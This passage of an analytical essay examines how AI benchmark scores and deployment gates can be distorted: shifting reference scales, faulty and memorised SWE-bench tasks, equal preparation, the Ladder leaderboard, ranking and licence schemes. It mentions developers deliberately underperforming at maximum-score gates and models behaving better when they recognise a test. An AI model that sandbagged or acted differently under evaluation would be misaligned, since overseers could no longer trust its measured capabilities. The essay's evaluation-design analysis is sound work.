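The experts answered only questions in their own specialities, and the researchers compared the model with each expert on that expert's questions. This is a stricter comparison than asking every expert every question, because a specialist in influenza doesn't lose points on questions about herpes. So o3's percentile compares it with specialists in their own fields, not with virologists in general. The group had only a few dozen people, so replacing one strong expert with a weak one could move the model's percentile by about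 three points.

The experts could search the internet, so the percentile reflects more than a model's advantage in memorised facts. But a virologist whose experiment failed would normally also ask a colleague or repeat a step. The experts' motivation is harder to judge from a percentile. An expert who loses nothing by giving a wrong answer may abandon a difficult question early, while a developer can let its model work on the same question for as long as it likes. Low effort by the experts raises the model's percentile, just as an unprepared norm group raised the percentiles of American schools. When a model must score below a maximum to be deployed, this error is cautious because it makes the model look more dangerous.

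When the percentile scale appeared, o3 was already at the 94th percentile, so later models could rise by at most six points, even though o3 had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 later scored 67.4 percent. Its raw score is well above o3's, but its percentile can be only slightly higher.

Human references can also be wrong. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) sets tasks from mathematical modelling contests and defines 100 percent as the result in one prize-winning human paper. When its makers reproduced the 18 winning results, they found that two were impossible. One paper, on planting crops, had constraints that no plan could satisfy all at once. The other gave a top speed of 1.41 metres per second for a procession of dancers carrying a long dragon, at which one of the dragon's handles would have moved too fast. The makers lowered it to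 1.25 metres per second.

If the benchmark's makers had kept the impossible speed, every model would have lost points for failing to match it for as long as the reference stayed fixed. Correcting such an error changes the scores of models that haven't changed. The makers conclude that outsiders must be able to inspect where a reference comes from. This would matter even more if the score decided whether a model was released.

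### When the reference changes

Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on about ten evaluations. It regularly replaces tests that have become too easy for models. VentureBeat reports that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 was introduced. As of 6 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with a score of 63 under version 4.1.1. The same model scored 51 under version 4.3, released in September.

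Artificial Analysis made its index harder; Opus 5 didn't get worse. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of difficult science questions, and added harder tests of office work and of reasoning about long documents. Version 4.3 introduced a harder set of programming tasks and replaced a banking test with a broader one. The changes gave models room to improve their scores again and made some gaming harder. The share of the index made up of tests with private questions or answers rose from 40 to 45 percent.

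Scores within one version are still comparable, but a difference between versions means much less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached 53, six points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5, and its page on GPT-6 Astra now lists a score of 57. Someone who saw only the two figures might think that OpenAI had improved the model.

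An evaluator can link two versions by testing the same models on both, just as the SAT's makers linked editions through shared questions. Artificial Analysis rescores many older models but not all of them. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of language models, added version 5 scores on 1 November. He lists no version 5 score for a model if Artificial Analysis hasn't published one, and he keeps the previous version's totals in a separate field. This avoids a false comparison, but models without new scores remain on the old scale.

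Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows a company changing its own reference while it develops a model. Reflection converts each test score s to

z = (s − f) / (h − f),

where f is a lower reference score and h an upper one. A model that matches the lower reference gets 0 and one that matches the upper reference gets 1. Within any one combined score, Reflection keeps both references fixed, but it updates the upper one as development proceeds. It states that combined scores are comparable only if they use the same set of references.

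On a single test, a new upper reference would only rescale the scores. In an average of several tests, it also changes how much each test counts, which can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose two models take two tests, the lower reference is 0 on both, and the upper reference on test 2 stays at 100.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average z if h is 50 on test 1 | Average z if h is 100 on test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
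| A | 50 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Model A leads until the evaluator raises the reference on test 1, and then model B leads, although neither model has answered any new questions. A developer that picks its references after seeing the results could therefore choose which model wins. Nothing suggests that Reflection did so, and updating a reference that models have overtaken is reasonable during development. Updating it becomes a problem if the developer then has to use the same score to justify a release.

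### Using such a scale at a gate

No published company policy appears to make deployment depend on a set ECI score, time horizon or percentile among experts, but such scales do inform the judgements behind some deployment decisions. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of online notes, Anthropic used its own version of the index, which combines internal and public benchmarks, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its scaling policy. METR cited a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend, when it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little additional risk.

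METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be right, but a gate based on the time horizon alone would have produced no decision.

A regulator or company would have to fix the version of one of these scales before using it as a gate, because a routine update could otherwise move an already approved model across the cutoff. For example, a maximum-score gate at 55 on the Artificial Analysis index would have blocked Opus 5 in August and allowed it in September. For an index like the ECI, fixing the version means storing the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes and estimating only the new model's capability.

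The evaluator would also need to add harder tests without losing the scale. This requires running the anchor models on the new questions, because their stored answers cover only the old ones. Companies withdraw old models from service, so the evaluator would need a right to continued access, or anchors whose parameters it can keep itself. One or two anchors would be too few, because a model may happen to be unusually good at the new questions.

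The rule would have to specify how to treat cheating and uncertainty before anyone runs the test. Suppose a maximum-score gate required extra safeguards above a time horizon of 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed below the gate under METR's usual treatment of cheating, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but exceeded it under another treatment, which gives 71. Even under the usual treatment, the confidence interval runs to 40 hours, so the result also depends on whether the rule uses the central estimate or the upper end. A cautious rule would use the upper end at a maximum-score gate and the lower end at a minimum-score gate. This would also discourage developers from seeking imprecise measurements, since a wider interval would count against them.

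A broad index is also a poor measure of a specific danger. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. A model built for virology could therefore score below a general threshold yet be more dangerous than many models that score above it. A gate for biological risk would need a scale made from biology tests, and there are far fewer of those to combine.

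Pooling scores from several tests offers little protection against a developer that wants a low score. A weak effort on one test will look out of line with the other results, but if the developer makes an equally weak effort on all of them, the scores will be consistent and the model will look less capable.

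## Other ways to keep scores informative

Fixed-reference norming changes how people read a score, but developers can still inflate it in the same ways. Evaluators can instead change the questions, the preparation, the feedback developers get, or the rule that turns a score into a decision. Most of the evidence on how well these changes work for AI comes from public benchmarks, where no cutoff decides whether a company may release its model.

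### Changing the questions

A model can't have memorised a question that nobody has published. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing AI models the way examiners run the SAT or the bar exam. Questions would stay secret until the test began, and every model would run in the same sealed environment. After each round, the evaluators would permanently retire a fixed share of the questions and publish some of them for inspection.

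This is expensive, because somebody has to keep writing good questions. It also gives power to whoever holds the questions, since outsiders can't see whether they are fair. Wohnig and colleagues propose spreading that power across a network of reviewers. They have built a platform based on this proposal, so they aren't neutral about it.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can store them. Unless a contract forbids this or the evaluator runs the model itself, a question is reliably secret only the first time it is used. An evaluator could use each question only once, but would then have no anchor questions for equating one version of the test with the next.

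New questions can introduce a bias of their own. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, because its makers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two models can each correctly answer half of the submitted questions, and their successes are independent. If the makers discard every question the first model answers correctly, it scores 0 percent on the rest and the second scores 50 percent, although they are equally able.

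Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI recommended and then abandoned show how quickly a replacement benchmark can stop being informative. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a problem in the code of a public software project, and hidden tests check the fix. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to stop too.

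Part of the trouble was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Many tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the problem didn't ask for. These faults, which lower scores, affected at least 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

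The other part was memorisation, which raises scores. The problems came from public code that companies train their models on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much that raised their scores.

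The faults made memorisation more valuable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled the software's release notes, which did mention it. A model that has seen the solution can pass a faulty test that an equally able model fails, so a fault that should have lowered every model's score equally can change their ranking. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people trust, but Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

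OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it searched that benchmark for memorised material, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI now estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249.

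The best model passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, or about 587, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the engineers said the main fault was tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, which inflates scores. Where the model passed other broken tasks, it may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered it, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two.

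The successor was better protected against memorisation but still failed, mainly because of its faults. New questions would not have fixed those faults if the makers had again taken tasks and tests from the history of software projects. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. It acknowledges that private, expert-written tests take a lot of resources. Outsiders also have more difficulty finding faults in private tests, and publishing retired questions helps only after people have relied on the scores. The successor and its predecessor were both public benchmarks, but OpenAI says results like these inform its deployment and safety decisions, so a faulty question can influence those decisions.

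### Giving every model the same preparation

New questions stop models from benefiting from memorised answers, but models that have practised the same kind of question still have an advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, assume that nobody can prevent such practice or reliably detect it. They propose giving every model the same large amount of practice before the test.

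In the example of the five candidates, unequal preparation added 0, 15, 2, 0 and 5 points. Suppose a course can add at most 15 points to anyone's score, and all five now complete it. Their scores become 65, 75, 81, 87 and 95, which puts them in the right order. The scores are 15 points too high, so the examiner also has to raise the cutoff from 70 to 85. This works only if the course is long enough to make earlier practice irrelevant and its maximum benefit is the same for everyone.

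Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the idea on 56 language models whose parameters are public. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because from about that time developers' reports began to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the training data. Newer models might simply have had more computing power, so the researchers fitted the equation

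A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power.

They then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. As a check, they gave some copies of older models extra practice and tested whether equal preparation would remove this artificial advantage.

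| Advantage in percentage points | Before equal preparation | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Practised copies over unpractised ones, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Practised copies over unpractised ones, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

None of the remaining differences was statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the training than the newer ones, as we would expect if the newer ones had already received much of it.

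Memorised answers probably don't explain the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, newer and older models did about equally well when the software checked which answer a model assigned the highest probability. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. They had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, which is a real skill but not the knowledge MMLU is supposed to measure.

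Equal preparation also changed comparisons between companies. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than two older families, but none stood out once all three had the same training. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) repeated the exercise with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. This suggests that uneven practice had caused much of the earlier disagreement, though agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is right.

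The method takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues trained each model separately for each benchmark, used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and left out models with more than 14 billion parameters to save computing power. Tests of dangerous abilities seldom come with a large set of training examples, and producing one could itself be risky.

Closed models pose a further obstacle because outsiders can't train them without the developer's help. The developer would have to offer a training service or do the training under supervision, and if it controls the training, it could quietly prepare the model better for a minimum-score gate or worse for a maximum-score gate. Putting worked examples in the prompt requires no special access, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already given each model five on MMLU and GSM8K, and the gaps of 7 and 19 points remained. Today's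 models may learn more from examples than those did. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version of equal preparation that needs no separate training data and makes rankings agree about as well, but it still requires training the model. Equal preparation can therefore work for closed models only if their developers cooperate, and neither of the two larger studies tried it on one.

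Zhang and colleagues describe the adjusted score as a measure of a model's potential after adaptation, and recommend ordinary testing for judging a model as it will be deployed. Users of a released chatbot get the model without the extra training, so a deployment rule that requires a minimum score on honesty or reliability should probably not use the adjusted score. The adjusted score is better suited to dangerous-capability thresholds, because attackers can adapt a model whose parameters are public, and extra training is a strong way to draw out a model's capabilities.

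### Telling developers less

Every score a developer receives helps it tune the next attempt. In Gallego's analysis of programs for graphics chips, the possible inflation grew with the square root of the number of rounds. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that slows this growth by not reporting small improvements. They intended it for competitions like those on Kaggle, where contestants predict answers that the organiser keeps secret.

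The Ladder compares each new submission with the best score reported so far. If the new one is better by more than a set margin, the contestant sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again. With a margin of 2 points, six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 70 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 70 |
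| 3 | 69.0 | 70 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.5 | 72 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 74 |

The contestant can't tell from the reports that the second submission scored better than the third, so they can't build on a difference that may have been luck.

Blum and Hardt demonstrated the danger with an attack that requires no skill. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least half right, and combines them by majority vote. By chance, the kept sets tend to be right slightly more than half the time on the questions the leaderboard uses, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. In a simulation with 12,000 questions, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, the final answers scored much better than chance under Kaggle's method but no better than chance on the other 8,000 questions. The inflation was small under the Ladder.

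The mathematical guarantee limits the error in the reported score to a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. With 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 increases this limit by about 11 percent, whereas an error that grows with √k would increase tenfold. The limit itself is loose, though. With 500 questions, as in SWE-bench Verified, and 100 submissions, the expression comes to 0.28, or 28 percentage points, before multiplying by the constant. For benchmarks of that size, the simulated attack is better evidence for the Ladder than the guarantee is.

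The guarantee covers only the best result so far, not every submission. Blum and Hardt needed this weaker aim because earlier work had shown that no efficient method can score every submission accurately once there are enough of them. The guarantee also assumes that contestants learn about the answers only from the leaderboard. If a developer has trained its model on leaked questions, the Ladder will report the inflated score.

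Contestants can defeat the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. On a site like Chatbot Arena, the organiser would have to treat all of a company's model versions as a single contestant.

The drawback is that contestants don't hear about small but real improvements. This seems tolerable, because when Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own margin to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed. Scores in that competition had not been noticeably inflated, however, so the experiment did not test whether the method prevents inflation.

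At a deployment gate, the Ladder would help only if someone other than the developer held the questions, since a company that tests its own models sees every result. The outside evaluator could report only whether the model had passed. At a maximum-score gate, a reported score that never goes down would prevent a developer from erasing a high result by trying again with less effort, though the developer could still make a weak effort from the start.

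### A second test with nothing at stake

Koretz and colleagues checked rising scores against a second test once, in one school district, but England runs such a check every year. *The National Reference Test* (2026), a guide for schools from the exam regulator Ofqual, describes how it works. A representative sample of Year 11 pupils, aged 15 and 16, takes a test with questions like those in GCSE English language and mathematics, the national exams that follow a few months later. More than 13,000 pupils from over 330 schools took part this year, according to Burge and Benson's *National Reference Test Results Digest 2026* (2026).

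Ofqual uses the results to judge whether pupils across the country have improved. In 2025 it saw no need to adjust grading in either subject, according to its *National Reference Test annual statement 2025* (2025). A year later it found a slight long-term improvement in mathematics but not in English. *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) reports that Ofqual told exam boards to take the improvement into account when setting some grade boundaries in mathematics. As well as exposing inflation, the reference test can therefore give a regulator grounds to let grades rise when pupils have really learnt more.

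The test is hard to game because it measures the whole country rather than individual schools. If one of 330 equally sized schools raised its pupils' scores by 10 points through coaching, the national average would rise by only 0.03 points, so schools have little reason to coach. However, pupils may not try hard when nothing depends on the result, as may have happened with the low-stakes exam in Brazil. Scores can still be compared between years if pupils' effort stays the same.

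A sample can correct the general level of grades, but it can't show which pupils or schools have grades that are too high. People who evaluate AI models can give the second test to every model and estimate the inflation in each one's score. Researchers did this for image classifiers when they rebuilt ImageNet's test set.

However, AI lacks the protection of having 330 schools. If a large gap between the two tests counts against a particular developer, the second test has stakes too, and the developer will prepare for it. An evaluator could avoid this by testing the released model through an ordinary customer account, without telling the company when. This would reveal an inflated score only after release, so the gate would need a rule for restricting a model that fails later. It also works less well when testing for dangerous abilities, because the filters on a released product may block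 the questions.

### Ranking the candidates

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted to limit the number of A grades. Solid As had risen from 24 percent of undergraduate letter grades in 2005 to 60 percent in 2025. From autumn 2027, instructors may give As to no more than 20 percent of the students in a course, plus four more students. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that the cap passed by 458 votes to 201. The faculty also voted, 498 to 157, to award internal honours and prizes by average percentile rank instead of grade average.

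In the model by Chan and colleagues, schools have no way to commit to strict grading. The cap gives them one, and a professor who grades honestly no longer has to worry that everyone else is being generous. But like any cohort norm, a fixed share of As hides real differences between years and between courses.

The four extra As make a big difference in small courses. A course with 100 students can give 24 As, while one with 10 students can give six, which is the 60 percent share that Harvard wanted to reduce. If a department split a course of 100 into ten courses of 10, it could give 60 As instead of 24. Professors can also give an A-minus to everyone just below the limit, so grades may bunch at A-minus. Courses can opt out of the cap, but they must then grade students as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and those grades don't count towards the percentile rank.

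In a student survey, 85 percent of respondents rejected the cap. Harvard Magazine quotes the classicist Richard Thomas, who fears "cut-throat competition" in small classes that should be collaborative. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, agrees that it discourages group work but thinks the benefit is worth it. Nobody knows yet who is right, and the university will review the policy after three years.

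Barlevy and Neal (2012) proposed a more careful use of ranks in *Pay for Percentile*, a theoretical paper about teacher bonuses. Their scheme compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started the year at the same level, and the teacher's bonus rises with the share of that group the pupil outperforms. Because only the order counts, the authorities can write a new test every year without equating it to the old one. New tests remove the reward for drilling last year's questions, and using only ranks prevents anyone from influencing bonuses by tampering with the scale. A teacher who obtains this year's questions in advance still benefits, because ranking does not correct for inflation that raises some pupils' scores more than others'.

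Ranking works well for awarding a fixed number of prizes to the most deserving candidates, but whether a system meets a safety standard doesn't depend on how other systems perform. Suppose a standard allows harmful help in at most 1 percent of cases, and the five systems on the market give it in 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20 percent. None should pass, but a rule that admits the best two would release the systems at 4 and 6 percent. If all five later improved to below 1 percent, the same rule would block three systems that meet the standard.

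Ranks also give developers the wrong incentives at such a gate. A company could pass because a competitor got worse, and would hurt its own standing by sharing a safety method that helped everyone. At a maximum-score gate, a model as dangerous as the average for its year would always get an average rank, however dangerous the whole field had become.

### Redesigning the gate

Frankel and Kartik advise putting less weight on manipulable scores. Evaluators could apply this by replacing a sharp cutoff with consequences that change gradually with the score. A developer whose model gets a middling score might release it only to vetted customers, or with closer monitoring, and face fewer restrictions as the score rises.

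Suppose passing is worth 120 units to each of the five candidates, and a candidate who inflates a score by d points loses d² units. With a cutoff of 70, the candidate with ability 60 loses 100 units to gain 120, and the one with ability 66 loses only 16, so both inflate their scores to 70. If the same 120 units are instead spread evenly over scores from 40 to 100, each point earns 2 units. Everyone then adds exactly one point, because a second would earn 2 more units but lose 3, and the candidates stay in the correct order.

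An evaluator can get the same effect by drawing the cutoff at random after the test. A draw between 40 and 100 makes each extra point worth the same 2 units on average. The table also includes a narrower draw, between 65 and 75, which makes each point in that range worth 12.

| True ability | Score with a cutoff of 70 | Score with a draw from 65 to 75 | Score with a draw from 40 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
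| 50 | 50 (fails) | 50 (fails) | 51 (18% chance of passing) |
| 60 | 70 (passes) | 60 (fails) | 61 (35%) |
| 66 | 70 (passes) | 72 (70%) | 67 (45%) |
| 72 | 72 (passes) | 75 (passes) | 73 (55%) |
| 80 | 80 (passes) | 80 (passes) | 81 (68%) |

The narrow draw discourages the candidate with ability 60 from inflating its score, but the one with ability 72, which would have passed the fixed cutoff honestly, now inflates its score to be safe. The wide draw almost stops the inflation but fails the best candidate about one time in three, which no regulator could defend for a safety decision. Graduated consequences avoid this randomness, so they are usually the better choice where a release can be divided into stages. They are less useful where any release would be too dangerous, and scores can still bunch somewhat at the boundary of each stage.

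Keeping a fixed cutoff secret also makes it harder to aim for, but a developer that can adjust its score and try again will find it quickly, since seven pass-or-fail results are enough to locate a number between 0 and 100 to within a point. Where developers set the cutoff themselves, secrecy would hide it only from the outsiders who might check it. Retries would also undermine a random cutoff, so the evaluator would have to allow only one draw per model.

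Independent testers remove a different set of distortions, as outside graders did in New York. An outside tester of AI models can fix the harness and the number of runs in advance, report every result, and put real effort into elicitation when the developer would prefer a low score. This takes time and requires access that companies may be reluctant to give. A tester that depends on the developer for money or future access has a reason to be lenient, like the auditors that Chan and colleagues mention. A developer could also submit one version and release another, so the rule should require proof that they are the same. A model may also behave better because it recognises the test, which an outside tester can't prevent.

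A regulator could also make a test costly to fail. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can observe what a system does but can't look inside it. The developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence caps the developer's earnings at an amount that depends on how the system performs. The menu works if developers with unfit systems expect to earn no more than the fee from any licence, and so have no reason to enter, while every developer with a fit system can find a licence that earns more.

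Suppose a system must answer more than 90 percent of questions correctly. One possible licence starts at the amount of the fee, grows by 5 percent with each correct answer and shrinks by 45 percent with each mistake. A system that is right exactly 90 percent of the time breaks even on average, because

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1.

After 100 questions, a system with 95 correct answers may earn 5.2 times its fee, unless a general ceiling on earnings is lower. A system with 85 correct may earn less than 1 percent of its fee. If the developer must pay for every attempt, repeating the test until the system passes by luck loses money on average. This would address the problem of developers using the best of many runs, which an ordinary cutoff does not.

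The paper's main result is that, apart from a technical condition, such a menu requires only that any random mixture of failing systems also fails. Otherwise a developer can combine failing systems into one that passes. Suppose passing requires more than 75 percent on each of two tests. One system scores 100 and 60, another scores 60 and 100, and both fail. A service that picks one of them at random for each request averages 80 on both tests and passes.

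To block every such mixture, the regulator would have to require a total of more than 175 points. But then a system that scores 85 on both tests would fail, although it comfortably meets the original rule. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues conclude that a checklist of cutoffs can be unenforceable in this sense even if each cutoff would work alone. Using a mixture isn't obviously cheating, since its users do get correct answers 80 percent of the time on both kinds of question. A regulator that cares only about averages could let the mixture pass, but one that wants each underlying model to be sound needs a different rule, such as testing the models separately, which requires more access than the paper assumes.

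The theory also assumes that developers know how good their systems are, that they respond rationally to expected profit, and that performance on the test reflects performance in use. The last assumption fails for a model that has memorised the questions, and the licence would reward that model. The experiments are small. In one, an image classifier that relied too much on the background of bird photographs failed to earn back a fee of 15, while a more robust one reached the ceiling of 250. The theory concerns requirements that a system has to meet, so it applies more naturally to minimum-score gates. Regulators would also need the power to limit what an AI company earns.

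### Matching methods to distortions

The table shows what each method does about four distortions. Fixed-reference norming would have "no effect" in every column.

| Method | Gains that all systems share | Unequal gains | Bunching at the cutoff | Scores held down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or secret questions | Removes memorised answers | Removes memorised answers | No effect | No effect |
| Repairing faulty questions | Removes points for incomplete work | Removes the advantage of knowing unstated requirements | No effect | No effect |
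| Equal preparation | Increases them, so the cutoff has to move | Removes most of them if the training is long enough | No effect | Helps if an outsider does the training |
| The Ladder | Limits gains from repeated attempts | Limits gains from repeated attempts | No effect | Keeps an earlier high score on record |
| Second test without stakes | Measures them | Measures them if every system takes the test | Reveals undeserved passes if every system takes the test | Little effect |
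| Ranking | Removes them | No effect | Moves it to the last rank that qualifies | No effect |
| Graduated consequences | Weakens the incentive | Weakens the incentive | Removes most of it | Weakens the incentive |
| Random cutoff with a wide range | Weakens the incentive | Weakens the incentive | Removes most of it | Weakens the incentive |
| Independent testers | Removes gains from a favourable harness or selective reporting | Removes gains from a favourable harness or selective reporting | Removes lenient grading | Removes weak effort by the tester |
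| Fees and conditional licences | Makes repeated attempts costly | Makes repeated attempts costly | Removes most of it, because earnings rise gradually | Not designed for this |
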